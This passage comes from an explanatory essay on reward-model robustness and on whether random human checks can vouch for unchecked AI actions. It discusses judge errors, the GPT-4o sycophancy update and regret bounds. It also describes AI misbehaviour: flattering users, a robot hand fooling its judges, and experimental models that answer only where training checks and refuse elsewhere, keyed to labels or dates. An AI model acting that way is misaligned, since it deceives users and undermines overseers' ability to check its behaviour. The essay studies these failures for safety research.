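A more direct way to look for spurious features is to change the wording of a response while keeping its meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) does this to the examples in RewardBench, using 28 transformations, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). All the top models it tested were brittle under these minor changes. Training them with regularisation, an added constraint on what a model learns, made their scores more consistent and led to policy outputs that automatic judges rated higher.

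Benchmark accuracy also doesn't reliably predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse performance after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their new benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling. But they warn against simply choosing the top-scoring reward model for reinforcement learning, because results can be considerably worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

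### Random mistakes and consistent ones

A mistaken judge causes a different problem, because the labels then support the wrong rule. The damage depends on the pattern of the mistakes. Suppose two judges each label 5,500 comparisons and get about 550 wrong. The first judge has a 10% chance of getting any pair wrong. The second is wrong only on the 10% of pairs in which a user has stated a false belief, where the judge always prefers the response that agrees with the user. The table shows the result if the reward model learns each judge's usual choice for every kind of pair.

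| | Random flips | Consistent mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the data | About 550 | About 550 |
| Agreement with new labels from the same judge | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong rankings among a million new pairs | 0 | 100,000 |

Random flips cancel out because most labels for each kind of pair are still right. With 11 labels on the same kind of pair, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. The consistent judge gets all 11 labels wrong on the affected pairs, and collecting 1,100 would only make the reward model more confident of the wrong answer.

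A reward model that has copied the judge's consistent mistake agrees with the judge's held-out labels every time, while one that ranks every pair correctly agrees only 90% of the time. A developer who compares the two on held-out labels will therefore choose the one that copied the mistake. The Atari system's allowance for 10% random answers doesn't prevent this, because it treats every pair as equally likely to get a wrong label.

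Even random mistakes don't always average out. When Tien and colleagues added noise to their simulated labels, including by flipping 10% of them at random, test accuracy stayed high but the policies became much worse. One simulated judge chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and got fewer than 3% of labels wrong. In the feeding task, the reward model trained on that judge's labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect labels on the labelled behaviour, but further from it on the behaviour that the policies produced.

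This may be because averaging needs many labels on the same question, and the pairs that distinguish the right rule from a spurious one may be rare. The length example has only five or six conflicting pairs, so one flipped label removes a good part of the evidence.

Human judges make both kinds of mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Davies and colleagues, points out that paying judges per example encourages them to cut corners, and that different judges can make the same mistake, such as preferring evasive answers. Judges may also lack the information they need. The paper describes a robotic hand that people tried to train to grasp an object, judging it from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead, because the judges could not see the difference.

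More time does not always solve this. In a 2022 study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. If judges cannot distinguish a convincing wrong answer from a right one, their labels don't teach the reward model to score them differently. Training then favours whichever is easier for the policy to produce. Confident wording can also win approval for a wrong answer.

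### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A consistent preference among users contributed to a failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, one of which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

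A modest change in weights can reverse a policy's incentives. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. If ratings have 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer leads by $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ points. If ratings have 40%, it trails by $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ points.

OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the company had added to training. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that agrees with them more will score better in both training and the trial.

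Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because the user results were positive, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its account does not separate the effect of the user ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the case shows that ratings can contribute to such a failure, but not how much they did.

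### New raters, new subjects and harder tasks

Labels that are accurate for the people who gave them can be wrong for others. Suppose 70% of a company's raters prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 30% prefer gentle feedback. A reward model trained on their pooled comparisons scores blunt feedback higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85 points, and a policy trained to maximise that score will be blunt with everyone. If 70% of the eventual users prefer gentle feedback, the policy will suit only the other 30%.

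Casper and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. A test on held-out comparisons from the same raters cannot show whether their preferences carry over to anyone else. To test that, the developer has to leave some raters out of training entirely and test on their judgements. Preferences can differ a lot between groups. In the 2019 summarisation study by Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers agreed with the hired judges much less often than with one another.

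Reward models have transferred unevenly to new subjects. *MemReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from questions in ten benchmarks and then scored answers to questions in three others, which covered mathematics and everyday reasoning. Policies trained with this reward model and only 20% of the true labels came within 0.23 and 0.75 points of policies trained with all of them. Those labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so fewer competing rules fit them than fit human preferences.

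*RM-OPD* (2026) tested a reward model on chat and writing after training it on three other fields. Its accuracy on one chat benchmark was 61%, up from 59% before training. On creative writing, it was better than a model trained on the three fields together at choosing the best of several responses, but worse at comparing pairs.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) shows that more varied training data can help a scorer judge attempts by unfamiliar language models without helping it on unfamiliar benchmarks. It trained a scorer to separate AI agents' successful attempts from failed ones. When the attempts came from a model the scorer had not seen, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 79.5% of the time after training on one other model's attempts and 83.5% after training on two models', close to the 86% for familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained version,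 no matter how many benchmarks it had trained on.

Results in robotics are similarly mixed. In *RoboReward* (2026), 22 models watched videos of robots and rated their progress from 1 to 5. The best model overall was off by an average of 1.4 points on one two-armed robot. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a reward model on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one, which was difficult with a small data set. A reward model that had learned only to favour outward movement would give lower scores as the drawer closed.

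People may also be unable to judge harder tasks. One proposed solution, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains the reward model on easy tasks that people judge well and applies it to hard ones. Another, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a capable model on labels from a less capable judge, in the hope that it will learn what the judge meant and not copy the judge's mistakes.

Both proposals depend on which rule the model learns. On easy tasks, an answer that looks correct to a careful judge nearly always is correct, so "correct" and "looks correct to the judge" fit the labels about equally well. If judges catch 99% of errors on easy tasks but only half on hard ones, a reward model that learned "looks correct to the judge" would pass almost any test on easy tasks but approve half of the flawed answers to hard ones.

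To measure this, researchers need hard tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They can hide the answers during training and use them afterwards to check the scores. But a good result would not show that the scores are accurate for research plans or policy proposals, which have no answer key and where persuasive writing may affect the scores more.

### Does broad pretraining favour the intended rule?

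In their robot experiments, Tien and colleagues trained small reward models from scratch, so the models had no prior information that people want food in their mouths and not behind their heads. Pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about what people want, which may help it learn the intended rule even when the labels fit several. The itch-scratching result gives this idea some support, because the reward model did much better once it had the relevant concept as an input.

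*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tested a version of the idea with robots that learn from demonstrations. If a person packs a paintbrush for an art class, the reward model may learn to give high scores only to paintbrushes. The method shows a language model the person's demonstrations alongside other runs and prompts it for the intention that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the language model classifies it as serving the same purpose as the paintbrush, and the original reward model scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush.

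In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name similarity. Matching by appearance can, for example, confuse a paintbrush with a dish scrubber. But most people would guess the intentions in these tasks. Common sense is less useful when the intended standard is unusual or the demonstrations are mistaken.

Fein and colleagues tested two language reward models that shared a training method but started from pretrained models of different sizes. The one with 0.6 billion parameters favoured users' wrong suggestions 43% of the time, and the one with 8 billion did so 24% of the time. A stronger starting model seems to help, although 24% is still high for questions that the reward model could otherwise get right. Pretraining also teaches a model to recognise length, confidence and flattery, so a reward model can learn spurious rules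 based on these as readily as the intended one.

Adding variety to the labels helps mainly with the kind of variety added. In *Divergent Paths*, training the scorer on attempts by more language models made it better at scoring unfamiliar models, but adding benchmarks did not make it better on unfamiliar benchmarks. A developer who suspects that a reward model has learned a particular shortcut can collect pairs where the shortcut leads to the wrong choice, such as short correct answers against long wrong ones, or honest answers against flattering ones. A hundred of these pairs may be more useful than thousands of ordinary comparisons, if the judges can tell which answer is right.

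## Can random checks on a few actions vouch for the unchecked ones?

Random checks can show how well a system behaves on average, including on unchecked actions, but not whether any particular unchecked action was fine. They also usually miss a failure that happens only a few times. Paul Christiano, who set out semi-supervised reinforcement learning in 2016, has argued that good average behaviour is still enough under certain conditions. His argument has five premises, each of which can fail.

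### The argument for random checks

Developers usually label some data, train a model on it and then deploy the model. Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes two ways this can go wrong. The situations the system meets can change after training, and the training data can contain coincidences that don't hold later, such as good answers also being long ones. He proposes continuing to train the system while it is in use. After each action, a random draw decides whether a person judges it, and the system trains on the judgements. He calls this counterfactual oversight because a person judges only a few of the actions but could have judged any of them.

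The argument needs these premises:

1. The random draw happens after the system has acted.
2. The system cannot predict the draw.
3. The person's judgement is right.
4. Developers retrain the system quickly on the new judgements.
5. No small number of actions matters much.

Because people choose which actions to check at random, after the system has acted, the checked actions are a fair sample of all of them. If a system mishandles 5% of 100,000 refund requests, people who check 1,000 at random will find about 50 mishandled ones, whatever caused the errors. A system that does well on the checked requests therefore does well on the rest, apart from sampling error. If the system could tell in advance which requests people would check, it could do well on only those.

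Christiano thinks the full scheme is more than most purposes require, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose which actions to check. He wanted to show that a very robust method with fairly low overhead exists, in case much more capable systems make the usual problems worse.

The premises about retraining and stakes cover the mistakes a system may make when the requests change, before people have checked some of the new ones and developers have retrained it. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if the damage in the meantime is small enough that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than a round of checking and retraining.

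He also gives a formal version. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the value of the outcome, $k$ the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to fall short of an aligned system, one that does what people want, by at most an amount of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

If each decision can lose at most 1 unit and $k$ is 10, the shortfall over a million decisions is around 10,000 units, or 1% of the maximum possible loss. If $k$ is 1,000, the formula gives a million units, which is the maximum, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible losses. At that $k$, the shortfall drops to 1% of the maximum only after ten billion decisions.

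We can count the shortfall decision by decision by starting with a run in which every decision is the aligned one, then replacing these with the system's actual decisions one at a time, from first to last. Each replacement adds at most $\rho$ to the shortfall, assuming that all later decisions are aligned, and together the replacements account for all of it. If a decision permanently disabled the retraining, $\rho$ would be enormous and the formula would give no useful guarantee.

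### Regret when most answers stay hidden

Regret is a system's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in a given set. If a system makes 60,000 mistakes in a million decisions and the best rule in the set would have made 50,000, its regret is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. Bounds that assume a fixed distribution stop applying when training changes the system's behaviour, but a regret bound can hold for any sequence of situations, including one that depends on the system's earlier decisions.

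Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, studied a forecaster that learns the right answer only when it asks, and may ask only $m$ times in $n$ decisions. The textbook version, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, set out, works as follows:

1. Each of $N$ candidate rules starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each decision, the program picks a rule at random, in proportion to the weights, and follows it.
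3. The program then flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability $m/n$. On heads, it obtains the right answer.
4. It multiplies each rule's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell n/m}$, where $\ell$ is that rule's loss on this decision (between 0 and 1) and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. On tails, the weights stay as they are.

The factor $n/m$ makes up for the unchecked decisions. When the program checks 1% of decisions, each checked mistake counts as 100, so a rule's recorded loss equals its true loss on average. With a million decisions, a million rules and 10,000 labels, the recommended $\eta$ cuts a rule's weight by about 5% for each checked mistake. A rule with 100 more checked mistakes than another has about 0.5% of the other's weight.

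The expected regret of this method is at most

$$n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}},$$

so the average regret per decision is of order $\sqrt{\ln N/m}$, whatever the number of decisions. A rough calculation shows why. If the program learned from the $m$ checked decisions alone, with an answer for each, its regret on them would be of order $\sqrt{m \ln N}$. The coin chose those decisions at random, so the regret on all $n$ is about $n/m$ times as large, which gives $n\sqrt{\ln N/m}$.

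For a million rules, $\ln N$ is 13.8. If we leave out the constant, the average regret over a million decisions with every label is about 0.004, or roughly 3,700 more mistakes than the best rule makes. With 1% of the labels, the average is about 0.04, or roughly 37,000 more mistakes, so using 100 times fewer labels increases regret only tenfold. If the same 10,000 labels are spread over a billion decisions, the average stays at 0.04, but the total rises to 37 million.

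No method can improve much on this in general. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that for any method using $m$ labels, there is a problem on which the average regret is also of order $\sqrt{\ln N/m}$, though with a smaller constant. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that the average regret can shrink to zero even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, so the labelled fraction can shrink to zero too, although the regret may fall extremely slowly.

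These figures are averages over the coin flips, and a single run can do worse. The book's guarantee for a single run holds with 95% probability and allows an average regret of up to 0.33 in the example with 10,000 labels. The actual regret may well be much lower, but this guarantee is far weaker than the one for the average over runs.

Fewer labels can be enough when the problem is easy. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) consider a case where one rule beats every other by at least $\Delta$ on average at each decision. For $n$ decisions, around $\sqrt{n}/\Delta^2$ labels then preserve the guarantee that comes with labelling everything. For a million decisions and $\Delta = 0.1$, that is 100,000 labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their program still decides at random whether to ask for a label, but it asks more often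 when the rules disagree. It nearly always asks when the weighted vote between two answers is evenly split, and asks about 4% of the time when one answer has 99% of the weight.

A person's check can also replace the system's decision. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a platform that can send $k$ of its $T$ posts to human reviewers, who make the right decision on each. When $k$ is above $T^{2/3}$, the regret is of order $T^2/k^2$ instead of $T/\sqrt{k}$. For a million posts, the threshold is 10,000 reviews, and with 100,000 reviews the regret falls from about 3,200 to about 100, leaving out constants. More than 100 of the unreviewed posts can still go wrong, because the reviewers do better on their posts than any fixed action would, and this offsets mistakes elsewhere.

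### Correcting a reward model's average score

A random sample can also show how far over-optimisation has raised a reward model's average score above what people would give. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general way to combine a few real labels with many predictions. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction for response $x$, and let $y$ be the person's judgement. With $n$ responses in total and $m$ checked ones, the estimate of the true average is

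$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all}} f(x) \; + \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{checked}} \bigl(y - f(x)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it by the average error on the checked responses.

For example, a reward model might predict that people would accept 90% of a million responses. On 1,000 of them chosen at random, it predicts 91%, but people accept only 75%. Subtracting that 16-point difference from 90% gives an estimate of 74% for the full million.

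The predictions also make the estimate more precise. The 1,000 judgements alone would give a margin of error of about 2.7 points at 95% confidence. If the errors $y - f(x)$ have a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined estimate has a margin of 1.9 points, which would take about 2,100 judgements without the predictions.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions, so a bad model widens the margin of error without making it misleading. *PPI++* (2023) adds an automatically chosen weight on the predictions, so that the method can rely mostly on the human labels when the predictions are poor.

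The guarantee holds only if the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution and the predictor is independent of the data used for the estimate, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out. If the reward model had already trained on the 1,000 checked responses, it would probably fit them unusually well, and the correction would be too small. Developers should therefore use each new batch of checks to measure the reward model before training on that batch.

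The 16-point correction applies only to the average. The reward model could be slightly overrating every response, or it could be completely wrong about one in six. The difference matters because reinforcement learning uses the individual scores. Splitting the checks among ten kinds of request would give some indication of which is true, but each group would then have only 100 checks and a margin of error of about 6 points.

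### Failures too rare to find

If 10 of 100,000 actions are disastrous and people check a random 1%, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%.$$

If a system mishandles 10 of 100,000 actions, reviewers would have to check a random 26% of all actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the mishandled ones. A common fault is much easier to find. If the system mishandles 1,000 of the actions, a random check of 1% will turn up about ten of them and will almost never miss them all.

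A run of clean random checks doesn't rule out bad actions among the unchecked ones. If 1,000 checks find nothing wrong, up to about 0.3% of all actions may still be bad at 95% confidence, because a failure rate of 0.3% would produce 1,000 clean checks about one time in 20. Halving this limit takes twice as many clean checks.

| Random checks, all clean | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a million actions |
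|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Random checks happen after the action, so they can only find damage that has already been done. If people check 1% of actions, a system will on average take 100 harmful actions before a person sees one. That may be acceptable when each costs ten dollars, since the developer loses about 1,000 dollars and can then fix the fault, but random checks are the wrong safeguard when each harmful action wipes a hospital's records.

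Christiano splits the problem of making AI systems do what people want into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. Random checks address only the first. For catastrophes, he suggests using a system that performs well on average to search for inputs that make another system fail. If the searching system fails 10% of the time, developers lose one test in ten, but the tested system does not necessarily fail on 10% of inputs. Developers can also freeze the tested system and keep testing it for much longer than they trained it.

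Repeating the tests helps most if their errors are independent, as with an ensemble of reward models. If the system searching for failures cannot recognise a certain kind, it will miss that kind every time.

### When the judge cannot tell

Random checks, like training labels, cannot correct judges' systematic mistakes. If judges notice only half of the bad actions and find none in 1,000 checks, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, twice the 0.3% limit that would apply if they noticed every one. The regret bound has the same limitation because it measures losses using the labels.

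Christiano treats finding a good standard for judging actions as the main difficulty that remains when the stakes are low. He describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great harm there if people could not understand the pieces, because each action would pass its check and retraining would then reinforce the behaviour instead of correcting it. He therefore uses the low-stakes setting to isolate this problem, which random checks do not solve.

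### From a list of rules to a neural network

The regret bound covers a program that keeps a weight for every rule on a list, and a neural network has no such list. If every possible setting of the network's weights counts as a rule, $\ln N$ is again about 266 million for a network with 12 million weights. With 10,000 labels, the bound would then allow an average regret of over 160 per decision, even though the largest possible loss is 1.

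Developers instead train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The standard regret bounds for this method require a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof of those bounds doesn't apply.

Christiano agrees that the bound is unproved for networks but expects something similar to hold in practice. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best network, this limits aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. He considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with this view and says new evidence against it would change his mind. His argument is a reason to test the idea on real systems, but it doesn't give developers a numerical bound they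 can rely on.

Real checks also reveal less than the theory assumes. In label-efficient prediction, one label shows how well every prediction rule would have done on that example. A person who reads one response learns whether that response was good, but not how good the thousands of other possible responses would have been. Christiano replies that the difficulty depends on how many options the system has to try at random before it gets a useful signal. If people sometimes demonstrate a good response, the system may not have to try many.

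Regret bounds also guarantee little about the next decisions. In the example with 1% of labels, the bound allows about 37,000 more mistakes than the best rule makes. If the system has made only 5,000 extra mistakes so far, it could get the next 32,000 decisions wrong without breaking the bound. When a critic raised this, Christiano accepted that a long run of bad results was possible and said he relied only on the average over an even longer run. He also accepted that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until developers retrained it on new data, which would usually come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

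### Policies that behave differently where nobody checks

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that show what can happen when training covers only some situations. They gave a small model, Gemma 3 1B, the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B".

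The researchers first trained the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers the A questions correctly and refuses the B questions, while "Bob" does the opposite. The model learned to respond as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on A questions. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero.

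The model still had the ability to answer the B questions, but training had made it respond as Alice nearly every time, and Alice refuses them. When the researchers trained on B questions instead, the model responded as Bob and refused the A questions. They found the same pattern in three other language models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

A simple formula describes the process. If policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the mixture and earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training questions, then training raises

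$$\sum_i w_i r_i,$$

which shifts the weight towards the policies with the highest $r_i$. Behaviour outside the training questions doesn't enter into $r_i$, so nothing in the training discourages refusals there.

Counterfactual oversight is meant to prevent this by drawing checks from everything the system does. If half of the checks had been B questions, Alice and Bob would each have failed half of them, and neither would have had an advantage. But low regret is of little use when every available policy is bad, so training would then have had to produce a policy that answers both kinds of question instead of choosing between two that don't.

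Random checks also cannot include actions that have not happened yet. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues marked questions with years from 2024 to 2027. They trained a model on a mixture of three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after more training on 2026 questions, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Its accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout.

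A developer who retrained this model every year on recent questions would see it improve on each year's checks and then fail when the next year began. Christiano's argument allows for such failures but holds only if the stakes are low and retraining is quick. A system that makes 10,000 decisions before new checks take effect could get them all wrong. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing date clues from prompts, which would make it harder for a model to behave differently in new situations.

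The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often ordinary training produces anything similar. The researchers deliberately put the harmful policies into the models, and none of the policies in the mixture answered 2027 questions, so training had no better one to select. The models were mostly small, the labels were explicit, and in most tests the model stated which policy it was following.

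### Rewards that nobody observes

Some actions have consequences that no check can reveal. Researchers study this using monitored Markov decision processes, a version of reinforcement learning in which every action earns a reward that the agent may not see. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example where the agent can press a button to make rewards visible. The best policy never presses the button, because the agent earns the same reward without seeing it. But the agent has to press it for a while to learn which policy is best. Human checks are similar. They take time and don't improve the checked action, so they are useful only for what the system learns from them.

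Apple tasting, described in a book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, is an older problem of this kind. A program sorts apples into good and rotten. It can open the apples it calls rotten to check them, but must sell the others unopened. If it never called an apple rotten, it would get no feedback on its mistakes. The remedy is to call some apples rotten at random and open them, which wastes some good apples but gives every apple a chance of being checked. The book's general method for such problems has regret of order $n^{2/3}$, about 10,000 for a million apples, compared with about 1,000 when the program always receives the correct answer.

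Random checks cannot help if the chance of seeing the result is zero. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It can never see what happens when it goes left. Because the agent is pessimistic about results it cannot observe, it rules out going left and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. This is sensible when a mistake could be serious, but the agent can never learn from experience whether it was right.

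*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if any policy could be the best one, given everything the agent can observe, as when the reward is never visible. The paper also lists conditions under which a table of estimated rewards is certain to become accurate. The agent must be able to return to every situation without limit, each action in each situation must have some chance of showing its reward, and every reward the agent sees must be true. The situations and actions must also be distinct items that the program can list one by one. Prompts and responses meet that last condition in principle, but a table with an entry for each would be far too large to fill in.

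Checking a random 1% of a system's actions gives every action some chance of being judged, unless judges can't review some of them, for instance because they involve private conversations or leave no record. The reward model can only score those actions by generalizing from what it learned about others, and no check will show whether it did so correctly.

Some decisions also have effects that appear only years later, too late to use in training. Christiano therefore sets a lower standard, that the system should do as well as an aligned one would expect to do given what it could know at the time. A judge can apply that standard without waiting for the outcome, but has to predict the outcome well enough to tell a good decision from a bad one.
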